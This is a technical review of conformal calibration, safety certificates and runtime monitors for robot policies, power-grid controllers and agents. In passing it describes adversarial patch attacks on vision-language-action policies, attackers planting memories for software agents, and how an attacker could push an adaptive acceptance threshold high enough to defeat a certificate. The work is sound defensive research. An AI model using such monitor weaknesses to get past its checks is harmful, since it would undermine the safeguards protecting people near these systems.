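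Reliably detecting a difference between true success rates of 40 and 60 percent takes about 100 trials per condition. Zhang and colleagues ran that many for each task on a PiPER arm, using the π0 policy and printed patches as the attack. In their pick-and-place task, success fell from 82 percent to 29 percent under attack, and their defence raised it to 55 percent. The 95 percent intervals for the last two figures, 20–39 and 45–65 percent, don't overlap. The defence reuses changes to the policy's image encoder that were learned from adversarial training on two other tasks. It needs no masks at run time but gives no certificate.

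### Abstaining from unsafe actions

*BOKBO* (Singh, Happi and colleagues, May 2026), which came three months before CertVLA, calibrated a test of whether a robot should act. The method adds random noise to a policy's action chunk to create several candidates, usually eight, and picks the one that scores best. A small network then predicts whether carrying out that action chunk would be unsafe, and the controller abstains if the predicted risk is above a threshold.

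An unsafe action is mainly one that causes too much contact force. The limit for each task is 50 newtons or 10 newtons above the 99th percentile of peak forces in expert demonstrations, whichever is higher. A uniform limit of 50 newtons would have classified 92 percent of the expert demonstrations with butter as unsafe.

Singh and colleagues set the threshold by conformal risk control, which extends conformal prediction from bounding the probability of a miss to bounding an average loss. They chose the highest threshold at which the share of calibration decisions that were both executed and unsafe was at most ε − 1/(n+1), where ε is the permitted risk. They repeated this on 100 random splits for each of five training seeds and checked how often the unsafe rate among executed test decisions was at most ε.

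| Permitted risk ε | Object: bound held | Object: abstained | Spatial: bound held | Spatial: abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | – | 100% | – | 100% |
| 0.05 | 86% | 22% | 83% | 26% |
| 0.10 | 87% | 3% | 85% | 5% |

At ε = 0.01, the controller always abstained because the smallest risk that 75 calibration decisions can guarantee is 1/76, or 1.3 percent. At ε = 0.05 on the Object suite, the median unsafe rate was 2.7 percent, compared with 8.6 percent without abstention. The bound held on 86 percent of splits, which is consistent with an average guarantee, since that allows some splits to exceed the limit. With five times as much data, the bound held on 94 percent of Object splits.

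The theorem in *BOKBO* is stronger than its calibration supports. The theorem limits the unsafe rate among executed decisions to ε, but the calibration measures unsafe executions as a share of all decisions, including those on which the controller abstained. If the controller executes 78 percent of decisions and 5 percent of all decisions are both executed and unsafe, the unsafe rate among executed decisions is 6.4 percent. The guarantee is also per decision, so the risk for an episode with many decisions could be much higher. CertVLA instead calibrates whole episodes.

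A single threshold for all tasks was also less reliable for some tasks than for others. In the larger data set, the bound held on only 71 percent of splits for the ketchup task. Separate thresholds for each task raised the lowest rate for any task to 93 percent, but increased abstention from 20 to 26 percent.

Singh and colleagues also tried using the disagreement between candidate actions as the safety score. It had a correlation of 0.98 with the amount of added noise, but practically none with unsafe actions. When the candidates came from the policy's own randomness instead of added noise, disagreement was somewhat informative about safety, but less so than the trained network's prediction. CertVLA measures disagreement caused by masks, so these correlations don't apply to it directly.

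## Measured coverage in closed loop, October and November 2026

A controller that acts on its threshold can break exchangeability, which reduced coverage to zero in the example with the backwards model. Two studies from autumn 2026 measured coverage in less contrived cases, one with a simulated robot arm and the other with a simulated power grid.

### A controller that queries more often when it is unsure

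The robot controller in *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* puts each request to OpenVLA-OFT in four wordings, the original instruction and three paraphrases. The model returns a chunk of eight steps for each wording, and the disagreement score is the average distance between pairs of these chunks. The arm carries out all eight steps before the next query if disagreement is low, four if it is moderate, and only one if it is above a calibrated threshold.

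The calibration used α = 0.1 and treated every query in a successful run as a separate score. New queries exceeded the threshold at measured rates above 10 percent, the most that would be expected on average if the calibration scores and the new scores were exchangeable.

| Calibration runs | Test runs | Queries above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Object suite | Spatial suite | 39% |
| Same suite, other tasks | Fixed query schedule | 15.6% |
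| Same suite, other tasks | Controller acts on the threshold | 33.3% |

The figure was 39 percent because the threshold came from the Object suite, where median disagreement was 0.012, and was too low for the Spatial suite, where the median was 0.023. The controller also has an alarm that goes off after several high scores in a row, and with this threshold the alarm went off in half of all episodes.

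Calibrating within the suite reduced the rate to 15.6 percent on ordinary runs, in which the arm ignored the disagreement and always carried out eight steps. Once the controller acted on the threshold, the rate more than doubled. Suppose a run takes 80 steps and the wordings disagree strongly during one stretch of eight. A controller with a fixed schedule makes ten queries, and one of them (10 percent) has a high score. The adaptive controller makes nine queries in the easy stretches and eight in the difficult one, so 8 of its 17 queries (47 percent) have high scores. The share rises because the controller queries the difficult stretch more often, even though the policy is no less certain than before. The measured rise was smaller than in this example, probably in part because the real controller also makes extra queries at moderate disagreement. The rise appeared within every task, so a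 different mix of tasks can't explain it.

The study limits its 10 percent guarantee to a version that only monitors disagreement, on a fixed schedule. But the runs that produced the 15.6 percent figure also used a fixed schedule. The calibration tasks differed from the test tasks, and that alone may have broken exchangeability.

These rates are shares of queries, not of runs. The median successful run has 13 queries. If queries were independent, a rate of 10 percent per query would produce at least one high score in about 75 percent of runs of that length. Calibrating on whole runs would use the right unit, but it wouldn't remove the effect of the controller, because extra queries in difficult stretches also make a high maximum score more likely.

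The adaptive schedule didn't measurably improve task success on the standard benchmark.

### Longer runs have higher maxima

LIBERO ends a run as soon as the arm completes the task, while a failed run continues to the step limit. In the Spatial suite, failed runs had a median of 28 queries, compared with 13 for successful ones. The maximum score over a run therefore tends to be higher for failed runs, even if the score contains no information about failure. If every score were drawn independently from the same distribution, a run of 28 queries would have a higher maximum than a run of 13 with probability 28/41, or 68 percent.

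AUROC, a standard measure of a failure detector, is the probability that a randomly chosen failed run scores higher than a randomly chosen successful one, so guessing gives 0.5. The number of queries in a run, used alone as the score, had an AUROC of 1.000. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* compared four scores on whole runs and then on only the first five queries, which every run reached.

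| Score | Whole run | First five queries |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement between wordings | 0.836 | 0.480 |
| Disagreement between altered camera images | 0.959 | 0.444 |
| Disagreement after adding noise inside the network | 1.000 | 0.539 |
| Inconsistency between successive chunks | 1.000 | 0.629 |

With only the first five queries, none of the four was distinguishable from guessing. But only 14 of the 500 runs failed, too few to detect performance modestly better than guessing.

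A harder version of the suite, with an extra mug as a distractor, produced 51 failures. The study compared only runs still in progress at the same query, so that it could use later queries without reintroducing the confound. Disagreement between wordings then had an AUROC of about 0.6 from the first query to the seventh, while the other scores were no better than chance. By about the twelfth query, two of those other scores had reached AUROCs of 0.70 to 0.79. The scores contain some information about failure, but far less than the whole-run figures suggest, and most of it comes late in the run.

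The confound doesn't invalidate clean coverage, as long as future clean runs have the same mix of lengths as the calibration runs. But it makes a calibrated monitor look better at catching failures than it is. Ward and colleagues also take a maximum over the run, so their detection rates would have the same bias if their failed runs lasted longer than their successful ones.

In *SentryVLA*, Lyu, Chen and Beksi (2026) truncated runs task by task before comparing failure detectors for π0. Their main monitor measures how unusual the policy's internal state is. On familiar tasks, it had an AUROC of 0.98 in the Object suite but only 0.56 in the Spatial suite.

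### A power grid with 41 calibration scenarios

The controller in *Koopman-Corrected DeePC with Conformal Safety Certificates for Transient Frequency Control* must keep three generators within 0.5 Hz of their normal frequency after a fault. It predicts their frequencies mainly from recorded data, narrows the permitted band by an error margin, and looks for inputs that keep the prediction inside the narrower band. It certifies an instant if such inputs exist and the margin fits inside the band for all three generators over the next four samples. If an instant is certified and the true error is within the margin, the frequencies are certain to be in the band at the next sample, 19 milliseconds later.

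A neural network reads the last 15 measurements and estimates how large each prediction error is likely to be. A single number multiplies all of these estimates to give the margins. The score of a scenario, which is one simulated run, is the smallest such number that would have covered the whole run:

R = max over instants, steps ahead and generators of (actual error / estimated error).

The study randomly divided 165 scenarios into 66 for training the network, 16 for deciding when to stop training, 41 for calibration and 42 for testing. With α = 0.05, the multiplier is the 40th smallest of the 41 calibration scores. The table compares the learned margin with a constant margin that was calibrated on the same scenarios but does not depend on recent measurements. The last column gives the number of samples at which a generator was outside the band.

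| Margin | Median size | Scenarios covered | Instants certified | Samples outside the band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 313 |
| Constant | 1.42 Hz | 42 of 42 | 0% | 378 |
| Learned | 0.45 Hz | 38 of 42 | 47% | 356 |

The learned margin covered 90.5 percent of the test scenarios, below the 95 percent target. Under the beta law, two misses were expected, and four or more would occur by chance 19 percent of the time. The result is consistent with the guarantee, but a test this small couldn't rule out a moderate shortfall.

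The constant margin had perfect coverage but was useless, because it was wider than the permitted band for two of the three generators and so the controller never certified anything. It would still have ranked first in an evaluation that reported only coverage.

Neither margin reduced the number of samples outside the band. During a disturbance, the margin often fits one generator but not the others. If no input can meet the narrower limit for that generator, the controller relaxes the limits for all three, including those swinging most.

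The lack of a margin in the calibration runs probably explains little of the shortfall. The study also applied the learned margin to test runs in which the controller ignored it. Counting only failures at the next sample, the margin failed in three of the 42 scenarios. Coverage was therefore at most 39 of 42 when the controller ignored the margin, and switching the margin on reduced coverage by at most one scenario net.

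In the four uncovered test scenarios, the margin was too small only at instants that the controller had not certified. No certified instant in the test set was followed by a frequency outside the band. The controller withholds certificates when the margin is wide, mostly during disturbances. This prevents false certificates, but it often leaves the grid without a certificate when it is in most danger.

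Further tests fell outside the calibrated distribution because each included a fault that led to the permanent loss of a power line. The calibrated distribution included faults without a lost line, lost lines without a fault, and faults with a line that soon reconnected. After the loss of the line between buses 8 and 9, the controller certified four instants in a row, each followed by a frequency up to 0.14 Hz outside the band. The margin was about 0.1 Hz, while the actual error was between 0.12 and 0.25 Hz.

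The calibrated distribution had included the loss of this line. The loss of another line, between buses 5 and 7, appeared in none of the data but led to no false certificates. An engineer therefore can't judge whether the guarantee applies by checking that each component of a situation is familiar.

### When the guarantee holds

Let Z stand for everything about an episode that the controller doesn't choose, such as object positions, the instruction, lighting and sensor noise. The controller, the score formula and the rule for ending a run together turn Z into a score, S = g(Z). If the episodes' Z values are exchangeable and g is the same fixed function for all of them, the scores are exchangeable too, because reordering the episodes only reorders the scores. The rank argument then applies. In the robot study, the calibration scores came from one function and the new scores from another, which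 depended on the threshold.

This gives six conditions:

- **Whole episodes:** Each episode contributes one score, because the queries within it are not exchangeable.
- **Separate data:** The episodes that set the threshold played no part in training the policy or fitting the score's scales.
- **Frozen settings:** The engineer fixed the policy, the score formula and α before looking at the calibration scores. Trying five formulas and keeping the one with the lowest threshold would make g depend on the calibration data.
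- **Same controller:** The calibration runs used the deployed controller, including its query schedule and any reaction to the threshold.
- **Same task mix:** Future episodes contain the same proportions of tasks and conditions. The 42 grid test scenarios included 28 faults but only one lost line, so their average coverage gives almost no information about lost lines.
- **Same stopping rule:** Runs end for the same reasons, at the same time limit.

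Together these conditions are sufficient, but not all are always necessary. The grid controller didn't meet the fourth, and its coverage was still close to the target. This result is experimental, and no theorem extends it to another controller.

Taking the maximum score over the whole run also protects against selection within the run. The grid controller decides which instants to certify, so a guarantee for one instant fixed in advance could fail at the instants the controller selects. *SentryVLA* has this gap because its guarantee is narrower. The method samples ten action chunks per query, predicts how far each deviates from what an expert would do, and executes the one with the lowest prediction. Its calibrated upper bound on the deviation holds for 90 percent of individual candidates. One candidate in ten could exceed its bound at every query, and the method could pick that candidate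 every time, without violating the guarantee. In simulation, choosing actions this way raised π0's success rate from 56 to 73 percent, so the ranking was useful even though the guarantee doesn't cover the chosen action.

### Whether CertVLA meets these conditions

Lu and colleagues assume exchangeability and don't analyse how the threshold τ might affect it. The following is an inference from their algorithms, not one of their results.

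CertVLA meets the first two conditions and largely meets the third, since it scores whole episodes and freezes the scales before calibrating τ on separate episodes. The requirement for the same controller is the problem, because early stopping lets τ influence which anchor the arm executes. The calibration runs came before τ was set, so they can't have used early stopping with the final threshold.

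The paper describes the calibration runs only as clean, unattacked episodes and doesn't specify which actions the arm carried out. The simplest choice would have been the actions the policy outputs for unmasked images. A deployed arm acts on images with one mask, which hides part of the scene. It might therefore take longer to finish and reach less familiar positions, and both would tend to raise its scores. The fraction of clean runs that pass would then fall below 1−α. The effect would probably be smaller if the calibration runs had used the anchor with the smallest disagreement, because they would have resembled deployed runs more closely.

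CertVLA queries the policy after a fixed number of steps, however high the disagreement, so it avoids the more frequent sampling of difficult moments that caused some of the trouble in the robot study. The attack-erasure theorem is unaffected, since it holds for any threshold.

An engineer can measure the effect by freezing τ, recording new clean runs with the complete defence, and counting how many pass. To restore the guarantee, the engineer could use two thresholds. The first, τ₀, comes from a pilot set of runs and is used only to choose which anchor the arm carries out. At each query, the arm carries out the first anchor whose disagreements are all within τ₀, or the anchor with the smallest maximum disagreement if none qualifies. A run's score is the largest disagreement for any anchor the arm carried out. The engineer then records new clean runs with this controller and calibrates the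 second threshold, τ₁, on their scores.

A run passes if its score is at most τ₁. Because τ₁ never influences the arm's movements, the calibration runs and the new run use the same controller, and the coverage lemma applies. The erasure theorem also applies, with τ₁ in the tolerance, because each anchor in a passing run is within τ₁ of all its second-mask answers. Using τ₁ requires another set of calibration runs and a full search at every query where no anchor is within τ₀.

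### Scores the controller cannot influence

The effect of the controller disappears if the calibrated score doesn't depend on the controller. *Certify, Then Select* (Moroncelli and Roveda, 2026) uses such a score for robots that must avoid a moving obstacle. The method draws several action chunks, usually eight, from a policy that it doesn't retrain. It certifies those that keep a calibrated distance from the obstacle's predicted path, then carries out the certified chunk that a learned critic ranks highest.

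The score of a calibration episode is the largest scaled error in the obstacle forecast. If the obstacle ignores the robot, the obstacle's path is the same whatever the robot does. The score then has the same distribution under every controller, and one calibration is valid for all of them. The critic may choose freely among the certified chunks, because the margin covers all forecasts in the episode at once. The theorem bounds the probability that the robot comes too close at any time by

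ε + P(B),

where ε is the miscoverage level and B is the event that the robot's own position differs from its prediction by more than the remaining safety margin.

The calibration doesn't bound P(B). Errors in predicting the robot depend on how it moves, so they still have the circular dependence. The theorem also fails for a pedestrian who steps aside for the robot. In simulations with a crossing pedestrian, Moroncelli and Roveda calibrated on whole episodes and made the robot brake when no chunk was certified. No contact occurred during a certified step. All 50 contacts happened after the robot had stopped, and the certificate doesn't cover a pedestrian who walks into a stationary robot.

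CertVLA can't use this repair directly. Its score depends on the camera images, and these depend on where the arm has moved.

### Repairs for a change in conditions

If the task mix changes in a known way, the engineer can reweight the calibration runs. Suppose 5 percent of the calibration runs involve drinking glasses and the rest involve mugs, but future runs will be split evenly. Runs with glasses will be ten times as common, so each gets a weight of 10, and each run with a mug gets a weight of 0.5/0.95, or about 0.53. The threshold is then a weighted quantile of the calibration scores and one infinite score, which stands in for the new run's unknown score.

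Reweighting can't make up for missing data. With 100 calibration runs in these proportions, the total weight is 100. If the new run involves a glass, its infinite score has a weight of 10, or 9.1 percent of the new total of 110. This is more than α = 0.05, so the threshold is infinite. If 20 of the 100 runs had involved glasses, the share would have been 2.4 percent and the threshold would have been finite.

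*Time-aware Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction* (Liang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) suggests weighted conformal prediction for conditions that change over time. An engineer could give recent runs more weight and accept lower guaranteed coverage. Weights are harder to find when the controller causes the shift. The robot study could correct for the number of extra queries, but the arm also reaches different positions when it queries more often, and nobody knows how common those positions will be.

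A shift-robust threshold requires only a bound on how the scores change. If up to a fraction ρ of runs may have arbitrary new scores and all other scores may rise by at most Δ, the engineer takes the 1−α+ρ quantile of the calibration scores instead of the 1−α quantile, and adds Δ. With α = 0.05, ρ = 0.02 and Δ = 0.3, the threshold is roughly the 97th percentile plus 0.3. If ρ is larger than α, no finite threshold is enough.

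The adaptive robot would exceed that limit. At α = 0.1, at most 10 percent of queries should have exceeded its threshold, but 33.3 percent did. Without a bound on how far individual scores could rise, the engineer would need a ρ of at least 0.23, which would put the required quantile above 100 percent.

Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, try to keep the required correction small. Their planner must avoid other agents whose behaviour depends on conditions the planner can observe, such as traffic density. They train a generative model on data from different conditions, use it to produce synthetic calibration data for the current conditions, and raise the threshold to allow for the model's errors. In simulation, a planner calibrated only on the original conditions had more safety violations, and synthetic data wasn't sufficient without the higher threshold.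 The guarantee still depends on a correct bound for the generative model's errors, which conformal calibration doesn't provide.

Setting a separate threshold for each task, as Vovk proposes for categories, removes the need to know the task mix, but a task without calibration runs has no threshold. The 165 grid scenarios included only 15 permanent line losses without a fault, so even using all of them for calibration would not have provided the 19 needed at α = 0.05. Separate thresholds also do not remove the effect of the controller, because the robot's rate of high scores rose within every task.

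### Adapting the threshold during operation

An engineer who can't predict the change may prefer to update the threshold continually. Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, do this for decisions in general. A control setting λ determines how boldly the system acts. After each decision, the system observes a loss ℓ between 0 and 1 and updates the setting:

λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + η(ε − ℓₜ),

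where ε is the permitted average loss and η is the size of the adjustment. A loss above ε makes the system more cautious, and a loss below ε makes it bolder.

The proof doesn't need exchangeability or any other assumption about where the data come from. Adding up the updates over t decisions and rearranging gives

average loss = ε + (λ₁ − λₜ₊₁)/(ηt).

It remains to show that λ can't fall without limit. For this, Lekeufack and colleagues assume that there is a safe setting, λ_safe. If λ stays at or below it for K decisions, the average loss over those decisions is at most ε. The setting λ then never falls more than Kη below λ_safe, so from the K-th decision onwards

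average loss ≤ ε + ((λ₁ − λ_safe)/η + K)/t.

If ε = 0.05, K = 5 and the starting setting is 10η above the safe one, the bound on the average loss is 10 percent after 300 decisions and 5.5 percent after 3,000.

This guarantee covers the long-run average, not the next run. After 1,000 decisions without any loss, λ has risen by 50η, and more than 50 complete losses in a row are needed to bring it back down. The bound allows such a series. Rahaman and colleagues make the same objection to adaptive methods in planning, which guarantee an average over time but not safety at each moment.

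The choice of η also matters in practice. Lekeufack and colleagues simulated a robot crossing a busy junction among recorded pedestrians. When η was too small, the robot became cautious too slowly and collided with them. The system must also observe each loss to learn from it, and for a robot near people that loss may be an injury.

If an acceptance threshold like CertVLA's were adaptive, the update would raise τ whenever too many runs failed the test. The controller can't detect whether those runs were clean, so an attacker could use a patch to force repeated rejections until τ was high enough for almost any run to pass.

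## What safety-critical control needs besides clean coverage

The safety benefit of clean coverage depends on how the controller uses the threshold and responds when a run exceeds it.

### What a wrong threshold costs

*Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* (2026) uses an acceptance threshold. A network predicts at each moment how likely a VLA model is to complete its task, and the controller ends the run if the predicted chance of failure rises above a calibrated limit. The calibration runs were all successful, so with α = 0.05 the controller ends at most one in twenty of the runs that would have succeeded, on average. If the limit is too low, the controller ends more of these runs, and someone has to restart those tasks.

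*Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (2026) uses a network to predict where a person's joints will be, and calibration to set an error radius around each prediction. A formally verified safety shield then assumes that the person is inside the resulting region. Between predicted moments the radius grows at 2 metres per second, a speed taken from an international safety standard, so a gap of 0.1 seconds adds 20 centimetres. If the calibrated radius is too small, a hand may be outside the region. The shield may then approve a movement that hits the hand, even though the shield's proof is correct, because the proof assumes that the hand is inside the region.

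A threshold can also be too high. An excessive error margin makes the controller overcautious or leaves it with no permitted action, as with the constant margin on the power grid. An excessive acceptance threshold is harder to notice, because every run passes. In CertVLA, the distance between two action chunks is at most 1, because Lu and colleagues divide each change by the largest possible change. In the earlier example with nine calibration runs, α = 0.1 gave a threshold of 2.6. If the mask that hides the mug has a scale of 0.4, its tolerance is 2.6 × 0.4 = 1.04, so any two chunks count as consistent. The certificate then gives no protection against a patch that only this mask hides, even though the clean coverage guarantee still holds.

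When an engineer calibrates on failures instead of good runs, α limits the dangerous error, which is a failure without a warning. Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, have a person watch recorded flights of a small drone and stop each one when it becomes unsafe. They calibrate a warning on the states where the person stopped the flights, so α limits the share of unsafe flights without a warning. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) similarly calibrates on action chunks that made a robot spill a bottle, to decide when a fallback controller should take over.

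### Risk among certified runs

Suppose an engineer has shown that a run is both certified and wrong with probability at most ε. "Wrong" could mean that the arm knocks over a glass. Someone who sees a certified run wants a different number, the probability that it is wrong given that it was certified. By the definition of conditional probability,

P(wrong | certified) = P(wrong and certified) / P(certified) ≤ ε / P(certified).

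With ε = 0.05, the bound on the share of certificates that are wrong is 5 percent if every run gets one, 10 percent if half do, and 25 percent if one in five does. If no more than 5 percent of runs get one, every certificate could be wrong.

*SafeCommit* (Akewar and Ranjan, 2026) proves a joint bound of this kind for software agents that act on stored memories, such as an old note that a folder is safe to delete. The method keeps a calibrated set of possible situations and allows an action only if it is safe in all of them. In a simulation with α = 0.05, a version that could not gather more evidence acted unsafely in 2.5 percent of all episodes. But it acted in only 47.2 percent of episodes, so 5.3 percent of its actions were unsafe. At that action rate, the theorem would have allowed up to 10.6 percent. The theorem also assumes that the true situation was among those the method considered.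 If it is missing from them with probability β, the joint bound rises to α + β.

A joint bound can also hold simply because few policies are unsafe. *DEPLOY-RL* (Jang, Baek and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for deciding whether a trained policy for an industrial process, such as papermaking, should go into production. The paper calls a policy unsafe if it fails in more than 5 percent of test scenarios, and it bounds the probability that a policy is both unsafe and deployed. If the limit is 10 percent and fewer than 10 percent of policies are unsafe to begin with, the method could meet the limit by deploying every policy. The calibrated correction wouldn't prevent this, because every safe policy has a score of zero and the correction would usually be zero too.

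The measured results are better than that. In simulation, 4.4 percent of deployed policies were unsafe, compared with 8.6 percent for the best alternative. The method gave a definite answer for 88.6 percent of policies, and the rest went to a conventional controller. The guarantee assumes that a new policy comes from the same population as the calibration policies, so it doesn't cover a developer who trains fifty policies and submits the best-scoring one. It also assumes that future conditions match the specified mix of 70 percent normal operation and 30 percent stress.

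Bounding the conditional risk directly is harder because this risk can rise or fall as the threshold increases. Suppose ten runs pass and one is wrong, a rate of 10 percent. If a higher threshold admits ten more runs, all correct, the rate falls to 5 percent, while the number of wrong certified runs can only stay the same or grow. Standard conformal risk control needs a loss that changes in only one direction. *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) uses one threshold to decide which inputs a classifier accepts and another to set the size of the prediction set. It targets the risk among accepted inputs and also requires a minimum acceptance rate, since a method that accepts almost nothing has little use. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) bounds the risk among accepted inputs, the acceptance rate and the usefulness of the decisions together,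 even when the analyst uses the data to pick both thresholds from a grid.

*Certified Safety Curation* (Haroon and Fleming, 2026) bounds the share of unsafe runs in a selected set of training data. It tests candidate thresholds from strictest to most lenient on 200 labelled runs and stops at the first that fails. With a permitted unsafe share of 25 percent and about 30 labelled runs above the strictest threshold, that threshold passes only if at most four of those runs are unsafe. A false certificate requires passing the first threshold on the list whose selection exceeds the permitted share. The probability of this is at most δ = 0.1, so testing several thresholds needs no further correction.

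Haroon and Fleming point out that δ bounds the probability of issuing a false certificate, not the share of issued certificates that are false. That share can be as high as δ divided by the probability of issuing a certificate. If δ is 0.1 and only one calibration sample in five leads to a certificate, up to half of the certificates could be false. Their procedure certified a selection on four of fifteen benchmark tasks and issued no certificate on the others. The certificate also covers only the training data. Haroon and Fleming measure the safety of the resulting policy but don't bound it.

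A simpler approach is to freeze the threshold, record new runs and count the failures among the certified ones. If n independent certified runs include no failure, the failure rate among certified runs is at most

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

with 95 percent confidence. *Conformal Orbit-Valid Trust Horizons for Equivariant World Models* (2026) certifies how many steps ahead a learned model's predictions can be trusted. It reports no violation in 50 audits, which leaves an upper bound of 5.8 percent, and 31.2 percent for a subset of eight. Getting below 5 percent takes 59 certified runs without a failure, the same number as in Wilks's rule, and about twice as many runs in total if half get certificates. The three certified successes in the real-robot test of CertVLA leave an upper bound of 63 percent, even if no certified trial failed.

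### Official failure-rate targets

*System Design and Analysis* (2024), published by the US Federal Aviation Administration, gives numerical targets for how often an aircraft system may fail, depending on the harm the failure could do. The last column below, calculated from the rank argument, gives the hours of recorded operation needed before a calibrated threshold can have a guaranteed miss rate as low as each target.

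| Severity | Possible effect on people | Limit per flight hour | Recorded operation needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major | Physical distress, possibly injuries | about 10⁻⁵ | 100,000 hours (11 years) |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few | about 10⁻⁷ | 10 million hours (1,100 years) |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths | about 10⁻⁹ | 1 billion hours (114,000 years) |

Shorter episodes don't help. They provide more scores per hour, but each episode then has to meet a proportionally smaller α.

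These targets are for aeroplanes, and a robot arm on a bench need not meet them, but they show the size of the gap. An error margin with α = 0.05 could fail three times an hour if episodes last one minute. If only one in a thousand of those failures led to a serious injury, there would be 0.003 injuries an hour, which is 30,000 times the hazardous limit. The comparison does not apply to an acceptance threshold, as long as the system can handle a rejection safely.

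Aircraft designers also need more than tests of a single component to reach one in a billion. The FAA generally requires that no single failure be catastrophic, so a catastrophe normally takes several failures together. If a margin fails once in 10,000 hours and an independent safeguard is unavailable one time in 100,000, the combination occurs about once in a billion hours. A calibrated threshold could contribute one of these factors. But the safeguards have to fail independently. Glare that makes a camera-based margin too small, for example, would also disable a fallback that uses the same camera. The FAA asks designers to consider such common causes, and its non-binding guidance adds that numerical analysis alone is generally not enough to show that a failure is extremely improbable.

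### One threshold over many runs

The FAA defines an extremely improbable failure as one that nobody expects to occur in the operational life of all aeroplanes of a type. Conformal coverage, by contrast, applies to one new run. If a threshold's true coverage is 95 percent, the probability that the scores of 20 independent runs all stay within it is 0.95²⁰, or 36 percent. For 100 runs, it is 0.6 percent.

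For a workshop with 99 calibration runs, the average chance that the next 20 all pass is slightly higher, at 39 percent, because the runs share one threshold and their failures cluster. By the beta law, the true rejection rate is between roughly 2 and 10 percent for 95 percent of calibration sets, so a thousand clean runs could produce 20 rejections in one workshop and 100 in another. An engineer who keeps records will soon notice if the threshold is too low. If the threshold is an error margin, though, the engineer finds this out from occasions when the controller relied on a false bound.

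An engineer who wants no misses at all in the next m runs needs far more data. Suppose the threshold is the largest of n calibration scores. No later run exceeds it if the highest of all n + m scores belongs to a calibration run, and under exchangeability, without ties, that has probability

n / (n + m).

For 1,000 runs without a miss, with 95 percent probability, the engineer needs 19,000 calibration runs.

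The misses may also concentrate in rare kinds of runs. If 4 percent of jobs involve drinking glasses, an acceptance threshold with 95 percent coverage could reject every one of them. The arm would then never handle glasses, which is annoying but easy to discover. An error margin with the same coverage could be too small in every job with a glass, which are the jobs where a wrong movement breaks something. Multiplying the miss rate by the average chance of harm would then underestimate the danger. In the simulation by Akewar and Ranjan, the share of unsafe actions was 1.2 percent when the memory was out of date and 3.9 percent when an attacker had planted it. Both are below the 5 percent target, but an attacker can choose which case arises.

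### After a rejection

After a rejection, CertVLA keeps the arm moving with an uncertified fallback, the anchor with the smallest disagreement found so far. This may not be the most consistent action available, because the search stops checking an anchor at the first disagreement above τ. Suppose τ is 1.2 and one anchor fails with a disagreement of 1.3, although a later comparison would have given 5.0. If another anchor's largest disagreement is 1.4, the arm still executes the first anchor, because its recorded disagreement is smaller.

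Stopping instead would have a price. If the real robot had stopped for good at the first rejection, its success under attack would have halved to 30 percent, compared with 40 percent for the undefended arm. (With ten trials each, that is three successes against four.)

Whether a fallback works depends on when it starts. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026), on learned controllers for mobile phone networks, distinguishes safe states from recoverable ones, from which the fallback can bring the system back without leaving the safe set. Suppose a quantity must stay below 10 and grows by 20 percent per step unless the controller pushes it down. A fallback that can subtract at most 1.5 per step can hold the quantity at 7.5, where the growth is also 1.5. Between 7.5 and 10 the state is still safe, but the fallback can't stop the quantity from eventually reaching 10. If the learned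 controller can add up to 1 in a step, the monitor has to switch to the fallback at about 5.4, because one more step could raise the quantity to 1.2 × 5.4 + 1, or almost 7.5.

Calibration on clean runs does not account for this limit. If the 95th percentile of clean values is 6, a monitor calibrated at α = 0.05 will intervene too late. The engineer must then accept more false alarms, strengthen the fallback or restrict the learned controller.

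*RESCUE* (2026) measured how often a failing robot run could still be saved. It took 66 failed runs of OpenVLA-OFT, returned to each point where the policy had produced a new action chunk, and tried again from there. A point counted as recoverable if the estimated chance of success was high enough. At least one point was recoverable in 14 runs when the policy continued, in 33 with a scripted recovery, and in 34 when both options were available. For the other 32 failures, no alarm would have been early enough. Among the 34, the last recoverable point came at a median of step 64, and for three quarters of them it came by step 80. In the paraphrase study, the better failure scores became moderately informative only around the twelfth query, or about step 90 at eight steps per query. The benchmarks differ, but this suggests that such monitors may detect many failures only after they can no longer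 be prevented.

It is safest to check the fallback before it is needed. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) describes one method that does this, called gatekeeper. At each update, it searches for the longest time the normal controller can run before handing over to a backup, such that the whole path stays safe. If that time is zero, the backup takes over at once. *Compiling Spatial Certificates into Temporal Contracts for Latency-Aware Control* (2026) gives each certificate an expiry time. A controller that checks every 20 milliseconds must switch to the fallback when 20 milliseconds or less remain, and the engineer has to verify in advance that the fallback is safe from every state where this switch can occur. The proof assumes that switching takes no time.

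*Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) connects a calibrated monitor to such a fallback. A drone navigates with a neural network that is unreliable on unfamiliar images, and it lands when their unfamiliarity exceeds a conformal threshold. Landing is safe only if there are no trees or roads below, so the controller keeps a safe landing area within reach while changing the normal flight path as little as possible. The recovery plan uses only information that remains trustworthy after the network fails. For an arm under a patch attack, the equivalent would be a stop that uses the joint sensors and ignores the cameras.

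Stopping isn't automatically safe either. *CoCoNav* (2026), a controller for robots in crowds, responds to a rejected plan by checking manoeuvres such as holding position, slowing down and braking. It counts braking as certified only if braking passes the same test as any other plan. If nothing passes, the robot brakes anyway and records that no certified action existed.

The system can also gather more evidence before it decides. Akewar and Ranjan's full method can run up to two harmless checks, such as looking up who owns a folder. This raised task success from 44.7 to 97.4 percent, with practically the same share of unsafe episodes. Their simulation always included a check that could settle the question, which may not be true elsewhere.

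A person may be the fallback instead. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (Feldman, Harp and colleagues, 2025) uses simulated flights to calibrate a warning that tells a test pilot when to abandon a manoeuvre before the aircraft becomes unsafe. When a design relies on the crew like this, the FAA wants evidence that the warning will appear, that the crew will recognise it and that they have a reasonable chance of acting in time. The FAA doesn't currently consider it feasible to put a probability on crew error, so an engineer can't multiply a monitor's miss rate by a pilot's error rate and present the result as a safety figure.

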